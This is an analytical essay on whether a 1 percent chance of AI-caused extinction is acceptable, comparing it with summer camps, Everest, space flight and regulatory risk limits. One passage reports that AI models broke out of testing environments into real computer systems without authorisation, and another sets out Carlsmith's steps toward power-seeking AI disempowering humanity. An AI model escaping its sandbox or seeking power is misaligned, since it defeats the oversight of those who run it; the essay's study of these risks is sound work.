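# The 1 percent risk of death as a yardstick for catastrophic technology, and the limits of comparisons with personal risk

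## What is the camp comparison, and what is it meant to show?

The camp comparison is an argument about how much danger a society may accept from a new technology. In it, a summer camp offers a child two happy months, but one in every hundred children who go there dies. No parent would send a child to such a camp. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) add that some of the engineers building it put the chance that it kills everyone at 1 percent or higher, and they conclude that society should refuse that risk just as firmly. The camp version is common but has no settled original. Better-documented versions use a taxi or an aeroplane instead of a camp.

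A probability measures how likely an event is on a scale from 0 to 1, so 1 percent is 0.01, or one chance in a hundred. Insurers estimate the probability of death by counting past deaths, but someone judging an event that has never happened can only state a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. A mortality risk is the probability that a person dies from a stated cause, either over a stated period, such as a summer, or per event, such as a flight. Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies, though some authors also count futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Superintelligence, the subject of most of the warnings, means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

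### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No parent accepts a 1 percent chance of a child's death in return for a summer at camp.
2. Advanced AI carries a risk of killing everyone that is at least that high.
3. A risk that is unacceptable for one child is unacceptable for everyone.
4. So society should not take the risk.

Few people dispute the claim about parents, but its strength as an argument depends on how a 1 percent risk of death compares with ordinary risks. If families routinely accepted a risk close to 1 percent from cars or swimming pools, refusing a similar risk from a camp would seem squeamish rather than principled.

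A camp's 1 percent death rate is based on a record of children who died. Advanced AI has no record of extinctions and could not have one, and nobody can run the experiment a hundred times and count. The first question is therefore whether the risk from advanced AI can have a number in the same sense as the camp's, before anyone argues over whether that number is 1 percent or 10.

Most of the dispute is about the seemingly modest inference that if one child's death is too much to risk, eight billion deaths surely are too. The two cases differ in more than the number of deaths. It also matters that one risk would fall on everyone at once, and that a parent has standing to decide for a child. Parents give proxy consent, meaning permission on behalf of someone who cannot give it, when they sign a school form, but it is far from obvious that anyone can consent to a risk on behalf of everyone.

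The premise about everyone also leaves out any benefit. The parent refuses a 1 percent risk of death in return for a summer at camp, which is pleasant but unnecessary. A parent who turns down the camp might accept the same odds from an operation that a sick child needs, which is why some writers ask whether building superintelligence is more like risky surgery.

Even if we accept all three premises, the conclusion follows only if no benefit could justify the risk. Whether any benefit could depends partly on what an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, implies about a 1 percent risk. It also depends partly on what limits governments and scientists have set or proposed for technologies that could kill everyone.

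### A taxi and two aeroplanes

The closest documented parallel to the camp comparison is in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) by Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two close family members when a bridge ahead has begun to lift for a waiting ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent probability of a crash that kills all four people in the car. The passenger might agree in a film, but a sane person would decline in real life.

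The taxi is closer to the AI case than the camp is because everyone in the car, including the driver, lives or dies together, whereas a parent who sends a child to a deadly camp stays safely at home. But it is less close in the benefit it offers, since five minutes is worth less than a summer at camp and far less than anything AI developers hope for. The benefit is kept small so that the ride is easy to refuse.

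Häggström compares the jump to Sam Altman's decision, as chief executive of OpenAI, about whether to release the model GPT-5. The essay lists three differences. The taxi passenger knows the probability, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also much higher with AI, which could do far more good than saving five minutes but puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. Finally, the driver asks permission, while Altman asked nobody or very few people. Häggström argues that all three differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the taxi driver has.

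The point about permission seems right, but the other two are weaker. An unknown probability may turn out to be lower than 1 percent as well as higher, so ignorance calls for restraint only with a further principle. Häggström supplies one, which is that developers bear the burden of showing, before release, that the risk is small. The essay also claims that the possible harm exceeds the hoped-for good by many orders of magnitude. That is easy to accept for a single commercial product but harder to accept for superintelligence, whose advocates expect it to cure diseases and remove other dangers. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on the essay, and no catastrophe followed. This settles very little, because a taxi jump with a 1 percent risk also ends safely 99 times in 100.

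Comparisons of this kind use aeroplanes more often than taxis, and usually with a higher probability of disaster. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, asks on its page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* whether the reader would board a test flight of a new plane if engineers thought it had a 14 percent chance of crashing. The 14 percent is the average estimate AI researchers gave for the chance that building a superintelligent AI would lead to "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". That is a looser category than a crash, and an average can hide disagreement between researchers who see almost no danger and others who expect disaster. The comparison also differs from the AI case because the passenger can choose not to board.

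The news site Axios offered a version that fits the AI case better. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the reader hears from Boeing's head of safety before takeoff that the *next generation* of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. Here the danger lies in what the company plans to build rather than in the plane at the gate. That matches the warnings from AI researchers, which mostly concern future systems. It also alters what the listener is supposed to do. Someone who fears this flight can get off, but someone who fears the next generation of aircraft has to persuade Boeing, or a regulator, to stop. The simpler form remains in use all the same: a popular political newsletter by BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) ran at the end of November under the title *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of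 Crashing?*

The camp comparison is persuasive because it involves deciding for somebody else, which none of these versions does. A passenger may take risks with their own life, but most people hold a parent choosing for a child to a stricter standard than they hold themselves. The comparison therefore starts from an unusually low tolerance for risk. That tolerance may not be right for a government, since governments approve roads and power stations that they know will kill some people.

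### Why the argument spread in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a series of posts on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation.

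Colleagues' replies gave the resignation much of its weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend), agreed in public that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in the same post Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees tend to worry more. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, reports that by 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. It also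 reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views.

Similar earlier warnings had reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. This time politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence.

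The size of the audience is poor evidence that the warning is true. Lichtenberg draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, whatever the evidence for it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones. The audience was also ready to listen, because many Americans had already turned against data centres over electricity bills. Axios reported some critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established firms. That charge is a reason to discount the companies' announcements, but it applies less well to Coxon, who had just left.

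That month matters to the camp comparison because of how people outside the laboratories heard the numbers. Axios explained that among AI researchers, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside the field hear a safety figure, and almost nobody would tolerate 10 percent from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Some heard it as parents. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs and knew the subject well, read the warnings a block from the school where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," Kinder told CNN's Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes putting off studying the question partly for a similar reason. Gowers reflected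 that coming to believe in a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years would mean having to look a one-year-old grandson in the face.

### One percent as an estimate and as a limit

People use "1 percent" both as an estimate of how large the risk is and as a limit on how large a risk anyone should accept, and the two are easy to confuse. Evidence about AI systems is relevant to the estimate, but the limit is a judgement about values, which experiments on a model cannot reveal.

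Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, used the 1 percent figure as a minimum estimate of the risk. In a remark that PauseAI quotes, Tallinn reported never having met anyone in an AI laboratory who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1 percent. This is one person's recollection of conversations, not a survey. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, used the figure as a limit on acceptable risk. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published in Fortune, reports Bengio's view that even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction is "not acceptable". Bengio applied the same standard to the destruction of democracies, which makes it very demanding, because a determined critic could find a 1 percent chance of that in many technologies that nobody proposes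 to ban.

A little notation shows how the two senses fit together. Let *p* be the estimated probability of extinction and *L* the highest probability that a society should accept. The camp comparison succeeds if *p* is greater than *L*. Bengio's remark places *L* somewhere below 1 percent, and Tallinn's places *p* at 1 percent or above:

*L* < 1% ≤ *p*

The argument works with any number between the limit of acceptable risk and the estimated risk. Choosing 1 percent is shrewd because it allows for a much lower risk than Hubinger's estimate, which is more than ten times as high. If 1 percent is already too high, people who disagree over whether the risk is 5 percent or 50 percent don't need to settle that disagreement, since either answer leads to the same decision.

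Two people can also reject the argument for unrelated reasons. One may share Bengio's limit but think the true risk is one in a million, while another may accept the 1 percent estimate but find it tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the second kind of view. Häggström recounts that Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the largest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for what advanced AI might bring. Aaronson set his at 2 percent, reasoning that other dangers threaten humanity and AI might save people from them. With that limit, he would have reason to stop at Hubinger's 10 percent but not at 1 percent. If they both accepted Hubinger's estimate, Aaronson and a defender of the camp comparison could agree about what to do in 2026 while disagreeing about the camp.

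Häggström argues that almost no one's limit is zero. Crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, surely more than one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and people still cross streets. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, invites readers who would never risk extinction for any benefit to stop reading. The others have to consider cases such as the first nuclear test, which went ahead while some doubt remained about whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Häggström declines to name a personal limit, but places it far above one in 10<sup>30</sup> and far below the present danger from AI, which Häggström's essay puts in double digits. A defender of the camp comparison is in much the same position, because the parent's refusal shows that the acceptable risk for a summer's fun is less than 1 percent,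 but not how much less.

A risk limit must also specify what it applies to. The camp's 1 percent is per child and per summer, so a child who attended for ten summers would face a total risk of about 9.6 percent. Häggström argues similarly that if 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each rival company's models too, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely dead than alive. If each release carries a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. At 1 percent, this happens at the sixty-ninth. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depends instead on a single unknown fact, such as how hard superintelligent systems are to control, the risks overlap and the total grows more slowly.

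Stating the period an estimate covers is just as important. Hubinger's figure covers a decade, and a 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is slightly more than 1 percent a year. Two people who quote 1 percent and 10 percent may therefore agree about the danger, if the first means per year and the second means per decade.

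## How large is a 1 percent risk of death by ordinary standards?

Percentages are too coarse for most everyday dangers, so people who study risk often use micromorts, a unit introduced by Ronald Howard, who taught decision analysis at Stanford University. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a 1 percent risk is 10,000 micromorts. The United States Parachute Association recorded ten deaths in about 3.65 million skydives in 2023, or slightly under three micromorts a jump. A parachutist would have to jump more than 3,600 times to face the same risk as a child who spends one summer at the imaginary camp.

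The combined risk from many small risks is very nearly their sum, so 10,000 separate risks of one micromort each come to 0.995 percent. We can therefore ask how much ordinary living carries the same risk as the camp.

### Seventy years of childhood in one summer

Children of camp age have the lowest death rate of any age group in the United States. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 5,658 deaths at ages 5 to 14 in 2025, or 14.0 per 100,000 children. That is 140 micromorts a year from all causes. The camp's 1 percent risk is 10,000 micromorts, which equals about 71 years of ordinary childhood risk in one summer. It is more than 400 times the risk a child faces in two months at home, which is about 23 micromorts.

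The 2025 figures are provisional, and the final count will probably be a little higher because deaths from injuries take longer to report. This barely affects the answer. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives a final rate of 14.5 per 100,000 for 2024, which makes the camp equal to 69 years instead of 71.

A life table follows 100,000 imaginary newborns through life, applying the death rates recorded at each age in a single year. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), 99,344 of them reach their fifth birthday, and 142 of those die before their fifteenth. By the twentieth birthday 98,950 are still alive, so about 1.05 percent of the original 100,000 have died, more than half of them in their first year. One summer at the camp would therefore carry about the same risk of death as the first twenty years of life.

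The same 1 percent looks quite different at other ages:

| Age | Chance of dying within a year, in micromorts | Time needed to run a 1 percent risk at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 102 years |
| 14 | 274 | 36 years |
| 20 | 714 | 14 years |
| 30 | 1,269 | 8 years |
| 45 | 2,786 | 3.6 years |
| 62 | 10,252 | just under a year |
| 80 | 46,154 | 2.6 months |
| 90 | 138,036 | 26 days |

An American's yearly risk of death first passes 1 percent at age 62 (60 for men and 66 for women). A grandparent may therefore face the same risk every year as the child at the camp, though few people of that age think they are in great danger. But the child would lose more years of life. A ten-year-old American can expect to live another 69.5 years, so a 1 percent risk of death shortens life expectancy by about eight months. At 62, with 22 years left, the same risk shortens it by less than three months.

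The tables also show that at 2024 death rates, 2.0 percent of Black children in the United States die before the age of 20, against 0.9 percent of white children. That gap is larger than the camp's 1 percent, and the country has tolerated it for generations, even though parents would take a child out of a deadly camp within the hour. The gap builds up over twenty years, through many causes, and nobody is asked to accept it. Its persistence doesn't make it acceptable, but it does show that what people tolerate when nobody has to choose can differ greatly from what they refuse when they face a clear choice.

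### Deaths at real camps

The United States appears to have no national register of deaths at summer camps, but some states collect reports. The New York State Department of Health's *2024 Children's Camps Incident Summary Report* covers 2,408 regulated camps, which reported no deaths that year. The department estimates that more than 900,000 children attend the state's camps each year. If 1 percent of them had died, the camps would have reported about 9,000 deaths.

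They did report 565 injuries, including 289 broken bones, along with outbreaks of head lice, pink eye and COVID-19. Altogether, 1,534 people were hurt, fell ill or had some other reportable mishap, fewer than two for every thousand campers. A child at the imaginary camp is about six times as likely to die as a New York camper is to have a reportable injury, illness or other mishap.

A year without deaths is still compatible with a small risk. If each of 900,000 children independently ran a risk *p*, the chance of a season without a death would be (1 − *p*)<sup>900,000</sup>, which drops below 5 percent once *p* is more than about 3.3 micromorts. So the New York record suggests a risk of no more than three or four micromorts per child, provided that camps report their deaths, which they don't always do. In an investigation published by IJEC, an outlet for student journalism, an Indiana University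 team found that deaths and injuries at camps were missing from Indiana's records even though reporting was mandatory. But even if New York had missed a hundred deaths, the risk would be about 110 micromorts, roughly a ninetieth of the imaginary camp's.

The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness, because the worst camp accidents kill many children at once. Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Camp Mystic, a girls' camp in Texas. FOX 4's *New report details key failings by Camp Mystic during deadly 2025 floods* reports that 25 campers, two counsellors and the camp's director died, and that the camp was responsible for 557 girls at the time. Most of the victims were under ten, and ABC News' *Camp Mystic relied on teen counselors with no emergency training, investigator says* adds that some were at camp for the first time.

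The 2025 flood at Camp Mystic killed 25 of 557 girls, or 4.5 percent. A disaster on this scale would have to happen every four or five years for a camp of that size to average 1 percent per summer. American camps serve 26 million campers a year, according to an American Camp Association description in Washington Parent, so the deaths at Camp Mystic added about one micromort to the average American camper's risk for 2025. If 1 percent of those campers died each year, there would be 260,000 deaths, about 46 times the annual number of deaths from all causes among children aged 5 to 14.

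The aftermath is about as close as we can get to a real test of the premise about parents. Michigan Public's *Ask your kids' camps these key questions about heat and flood safety* (2025) found that families across the country were questioning whether camps were safe. Texas legislators called more than 140 witnesses and passed new safety laws within about two months. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) then concluded that the camp had no emergency plans that met state requirements and failed to evacuate in time despite ample opportunity. All this followed one disaster, and nobody suggested that good swimming and riding could justify a camp losing five or six girls every summer.

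### Where adults accept about 1 percent

Some adults do take a risk of this size, most famously by climbing Mount Everest. In *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020) compared 2,211 people who first tried the mountain between 1990 and 2005 with 3,620 who first tried it between 2006 and 2019. The share who reached the summit rose from about a third to about two-thirds, while the share who died stayed at around 1 percent. An expedition usually lasts about two months, so a climber faces about the same risk as someone at the camp, over about the same length of time.

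Space flight has been slightly riskier. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, those of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1.5 percent per flight, or about 15,000 micromorts. Patients accept a similar risk when they have heart surgery. In the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' national registry, about 2 percent of Americans who have a coronary bypass die in hospital or within thirty days, and the risk is nearer 1 percent for a fairly healthy patient whose operation is planned in advance.

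These people go ahead partly because they decide for themselves, know roughly what the danger is, and stand to gain something they value very highly, whether that is a lifelong ambition, a trip to space, or relief from a disease that may otherwise kill them. But a parent decides for the seven-year-old at camp, who cannot weigh a 1 percent chance of death and could swim at plenty of other camps without that risk.

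The seven people killed in the Space Shuttle Challenger accident included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle was to be lost. Working engineers gave figures around 1 in 100, and managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. Anyone who flew because they trusted the managers' estimate accepted a risk of ten micromorts but faced well over ten thousand. The Shuttle is therefore poor evidence that well-informed people accept a 1 percent risk of death for exploration, because some of those who flew may have believed the risk was far smaller.

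It is unclear how freely sherpas, the local mountain workers who carry loads and fix ropes, accept the risk of death on Everest. *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921–2006* (Firth et al., 2008) reports death rates above base camp of 1.6 percent for climbers and 1.1 percent for sherpas. Most foreign climbers go once or twice, but a sherpa may go every year, and twenty expeditions at 1.1 percent each add up to a risk of death of about 20 percent. Nobody forces sherpas to do the work, but many have no other job that pays nearly as well.

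A client therefore takes the 1 percent risk once, while a sherpa takes it repeatedly over a career. Lifetime figures can mislead in the opposite direction. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, puts the lifetime odds of dying in a motor-vehicle crash at about 1 in 95, or just over 1 percent. Parents who drive with a child accept a risk about as large as the camp's, but it is spread over a life of about 79 years, at roughly 130 micromorts a year, whereas the camp's risk is all incurred by the end of August. A critic who points out that families already live with a 1 percent risk from cars is right about the number but is comparing a lifetime's risk with a summer's.

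### What people's behaviour reveals

Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first influential attempt to systematically measure how much risk people accept. His paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* appeared in *Science* in 1969, when the nuclear industry was expanding and its supporters wanted to know what level of safety the public would demand. Starr used past accident statistics instead of asking the public. He assumed that a society adjusts its activities by trial and error until risks and benefits are roughly in balance, so that these statistics reveal what people find acceptable. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

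For each activity, Starr measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure, so that an afternoon of skiing could be compared with a lifetime of living near a power station. He measured benefit in money, estimated from what participants spent on the activity or what it added to their income. He then plotted risk against benefit and separated voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and smoking, from involuntary ones, such as the use of electric power, where some larger body controls the danger.

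The most famous result is that people seem to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit:

*R* ∝ *B*<sup>3</sup>

Under this rule, doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable. Starr also noticed that the danger of many sports was close to the average person's risk of dying from disease, as if people unconsciously used disease as a yardstick for how much risk to take.

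Starr's benchmark for risks that people choose for themselves was about one micromort per hour, or nearly 0.9 percent over the 8,760 hours in a year. The camp's 10,000 micromorts, spread around the clock over two months, come to about seven an hour, or about seven times that benchmark. If the child's exposure counts as involuntary, the benchmark falls to a thousandth of a micromort per hour, or about nine micromorts a year, and the camp's hourly risk is about 7,000 times higher.

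Starr's inference from behaviour to acceptance is weak. People may live with a danger because they have never heard of it, cannot afford to avoid it, or have no power to change it. A death rate from coal-fired electricity reflects the laws and technology of the time. It does not show that anyone agreed to those deaths in exchange for electricity. By Starr's reasoning, the gap in survival between Black and white children would also be acceptable. Starr also counted only deaths, leaving injuries and illness for later work, and money spent is a crude measure of what people get from an activity.

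Starr's data also could not separate the effect of choice from the effects of other differences between voluntary and involuntary activities. Skiing, for example, kills people one at a time, in a way they understand and while they have some control, whereas an accident at a nuclear power station might kill many people at once by means they can't see. People who use the factor of 1,000 to argue that society should demand very low risk from an imposed technology such as AI are therefore relying on a comparison that may have little to do with imposition.

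### Asking people directly

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, distinguished two ways of learning what risks a society prefers. One is to analyse recorded statistics, as Starr did. The other is to use psychological surveys. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) took the survey route in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

The participants were 76 people connected with the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Eugene, Oregon. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, swimming, vaccination, handguns and nuclear power. Participants judged either the benefits or the risk of death of each one, and said whether its current risk was acceptable or how much safer it should be. They also rated each risk on nine qualities, including whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether they think about it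 calmly or with dread, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

Participants thought most of the activities were too dangerous as they stood, whereas Starr's assumption implies that people should find existing risks more or less acceptable. The risk they perceived in an activity had little systematic relation to its benefit. The levels of risk they said *would* be acceptable, however, were higher for more beneficial activities. Participants tolerated voluntary risks more, as Starr had described, but they also applied similar double standards based on control, familiarity and knowledge.

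The survey supports part of Starr's conclusion but undermines his method. People do want a benefit in return for a risk, and they do treat chosen risks differently, but the accident record is not a reliable guide to what they want. However, the survey's 76 respondents were civic-minded residents of one university town, who do not represent the American public, and they could say that cars should be ten times safer without having to give anything up.

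In *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987), Slovic described a larger study from this research, in which participants rated 81 hazards on 18 qualities. Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, hazards that people saw as uncontrollable also tended to strike them as dreadful, catastrophic and unfair. A statistical technique called factor analysis reduced most of the differences to two dimensions. Slovic named the first dread risk, which combines lack of control, dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, unknown risk, covers dangers that are new, invisible, delayed in their effects, or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, while bicycles scored low.

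Dread predicted lay people's attitudes best. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments followed expected deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of the 30 activities, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. According to Slovic, lay people sometimes lacked information about hazards, but they also cared about things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as fairness and the threat to future generations.

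The size of the risk is enough to support the argument about the camp, though this research suggests that some of the argument's force may come from how the danger feels. Parents have every reason to dread a camp where children die, since they cannot control the deaths and the children never agreed to the risk. A sceptic could say that an argument that relies on dread proves nothing about whether a 1 percent risk is too high. But a parent who felt no dread and went only by the statistics would still find the camp hundreds of times more dangerous than two months at home.

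### The limits that regulators use

Some regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk because they cannot wait for psychologists to agree. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe such a number as one kind of risk acceptance criterion, a rule that says when a risk is low enough to take. Other criteria are not numerical, such as requiring the best available technology or the consent of the people affected. They point out that the choice between such rules reflects an ethical view that regulators seldom state openly.

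Britain has one of the clearest systems for classifying risks of death. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, divides risks into three bands. It normally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 (1,000 micromorts) unacceptable for workers. For members of the public exposed to a risk that someone else imposes, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year (100 micromorts). It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year (1 micromort) broadly acceptable for both groups. Koessler and colleagues note that Britain's nuclear regulator uses the same two figures for the public, counted per plant per year.

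A risk between the upper limit and the lowest band is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The idea goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. The judges held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so someone eventually has to put a money value on reducing risk. Under this test, a company must make a cheap improvement that would cut the risk from 90 micromorts to 20, even though 90 is already within the limit for the public.

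Most employers stay far below the 1-in-1,000 limit. British workers have recently faced an average risk of about four micromorts a year from accidents at work. The limit is meant for the most dangerous occupations, and even there the regulator expects employers to keep the risk lower.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in its 1986 safety goals that a nuclear plant should add almost nothing to the risks people already run, and it set its limits as fractions of those risks. For an average person living close to a plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk of death from all other accidents. The chance of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than a thousandth of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Xu and colleagues give age-adjusted US death rates for 2024 of 53.3 per 100,000 from accidents and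 139.4 per 100,000 from cancer. A thousandth of each is about 0.5 and 1.4 micromorts a year. The Commission calls these limits goals, and a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

On this scale a 1 percent risk is enormous:

| Yardstick | Micromorts per year | How many times larger 1 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for workers | 1,000 | 10 |
| All causes of death, US children aged 5 to 14 | 140 | 71 |
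| British limit for the public | 100 | 100 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 | 10,000 |
| US nuclear goal for accidental deaths | about 0.5 | about 20,000 |

No regulator with limits like these would license the camp, and children would probably get extra protection. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues. Such limits apply where someone else creates the danger, not to climbing Everest or having heart surgery, where the person at risk decides.

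The limits are less decisive against a technology with very large benefits. Regulators set them for factories, mines and power stations, which a society could build elsewhere, design differently or do without. Regulators were not considering a technology that might itself remove much of the ordinary risk of death, as supporters of advanced AI hope it will. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable AI systems. Separate rules also apply to limits on accidents that could kill many people at once.

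The comparison also depends on the period when the 1 percent refers to extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so an extinction risk is also a risk of death for each person alive. If the 1 percent is the chance of extinction within a single year, each person faces ten times the British limit for workers. Spread evenly over a decade, the risk is about 1,000 micromorts a year, which is the limit for workers and ten times the limit for the public. Spread over a century, it is about 100 micromorts a year. An inspector who treated extinction as only a large number of separate deaths would find this last figure at the limit of what British regulators allow a company to impose on the public, and would still ask whether the company could reasonably reduce it.

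## Can the risk from advanced AI be given a number such as 1 percent?

The camp's 1 percent is a frequency that anyone with the camp's records can check, while a figure for AI extinction can only be a credence, meaning a degree of belief. The comparison works only if a 1 percent credence gives people roughly as much reason to refuse as a 1 percent frequency.

Weather forecasts fall in between. Tomorrow happens only once, but we can collect all the days for which a forecaster gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain and see whether it rained on about a sixth of them. If it did, the forecaster is well calibrated. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, considers whether the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates could pass such a test. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) over the next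 century at 1 in 6, with AI the largest contributor at 1 in 10. Nobody can check these figures for calibration, because there is only one such century, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check them.

Even a risk with a physical record is hard to estimate, and the risk from AI has no such record. The French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the Moon's craters, which show how often large asteroids strike, to calculate a 1 in 300 million chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century. Ord's figure for asteroids is 1 in a million, 300 times as high.

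### What a credence can mean

Philosophers and economists often define a credence by the bets a person would accept. Someone with a credence of 1 percent in an event would pay up to one cent for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens. But nobody would be alive to cash a ticket on extinction. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the start of 2030. However, the bet is a poor measure of credence because it is also a loan. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, a rate many borrowers would accept even if they did not fear AI.

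A credence can also summarise an argument. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The steps were that people can build AI systems able to plan and act strategically by 2070 (65 percent), that they have strong incentives to do so (80 percent), that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40 percent), that some unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways (65 percent), that this leaves humanity permanently without power (40 percent), and that such an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe (95 percent). The product is about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate above 10 percent. Each number is still a judgement, but a critic can see which to dispute, and halving any two would lower the original 5 percent to about 1.3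 percent.

Stern objects that no observations exist to correct such judgements. He suggests treating them as rankings, in which case we learn little from Ord's table except that Ord fears AI more than asteroids. Rankings alone could not support the camp comparison, which depends on whether the risk is above a limit, not just whether it is above the risk from asteroids. Stern also suspects that published estimates of this kind succeed through their psychological effect. He thinks 1 in 6 is alarming enough to get attention, whereas 1 in 100 might feel small enough to ignore, a reaction the camp comparison is designed to prevent.

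The best defence of using numbers anyway is that decisions already depend on them. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the researcher who leads the largest series of surveys on this question, argues that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already guessing at the harms and benefits. Stating the guess at least lets others criticise it. The *FAQ* also warns that these forecasts are probably not very reliable, and recommends urgently analysing the risks rather than acting on the exact figures.

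Forecasters can also build a record on questions whose answers become known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to match humans at nearly everything would have "extremely bad" results, such as human extinction. The group's median forecasts for five tests of AI's research ability were mostly accurate. This suggests that the most worried forecasters can judge how fast AI is improving, but is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

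### What experts estimated by late 2026

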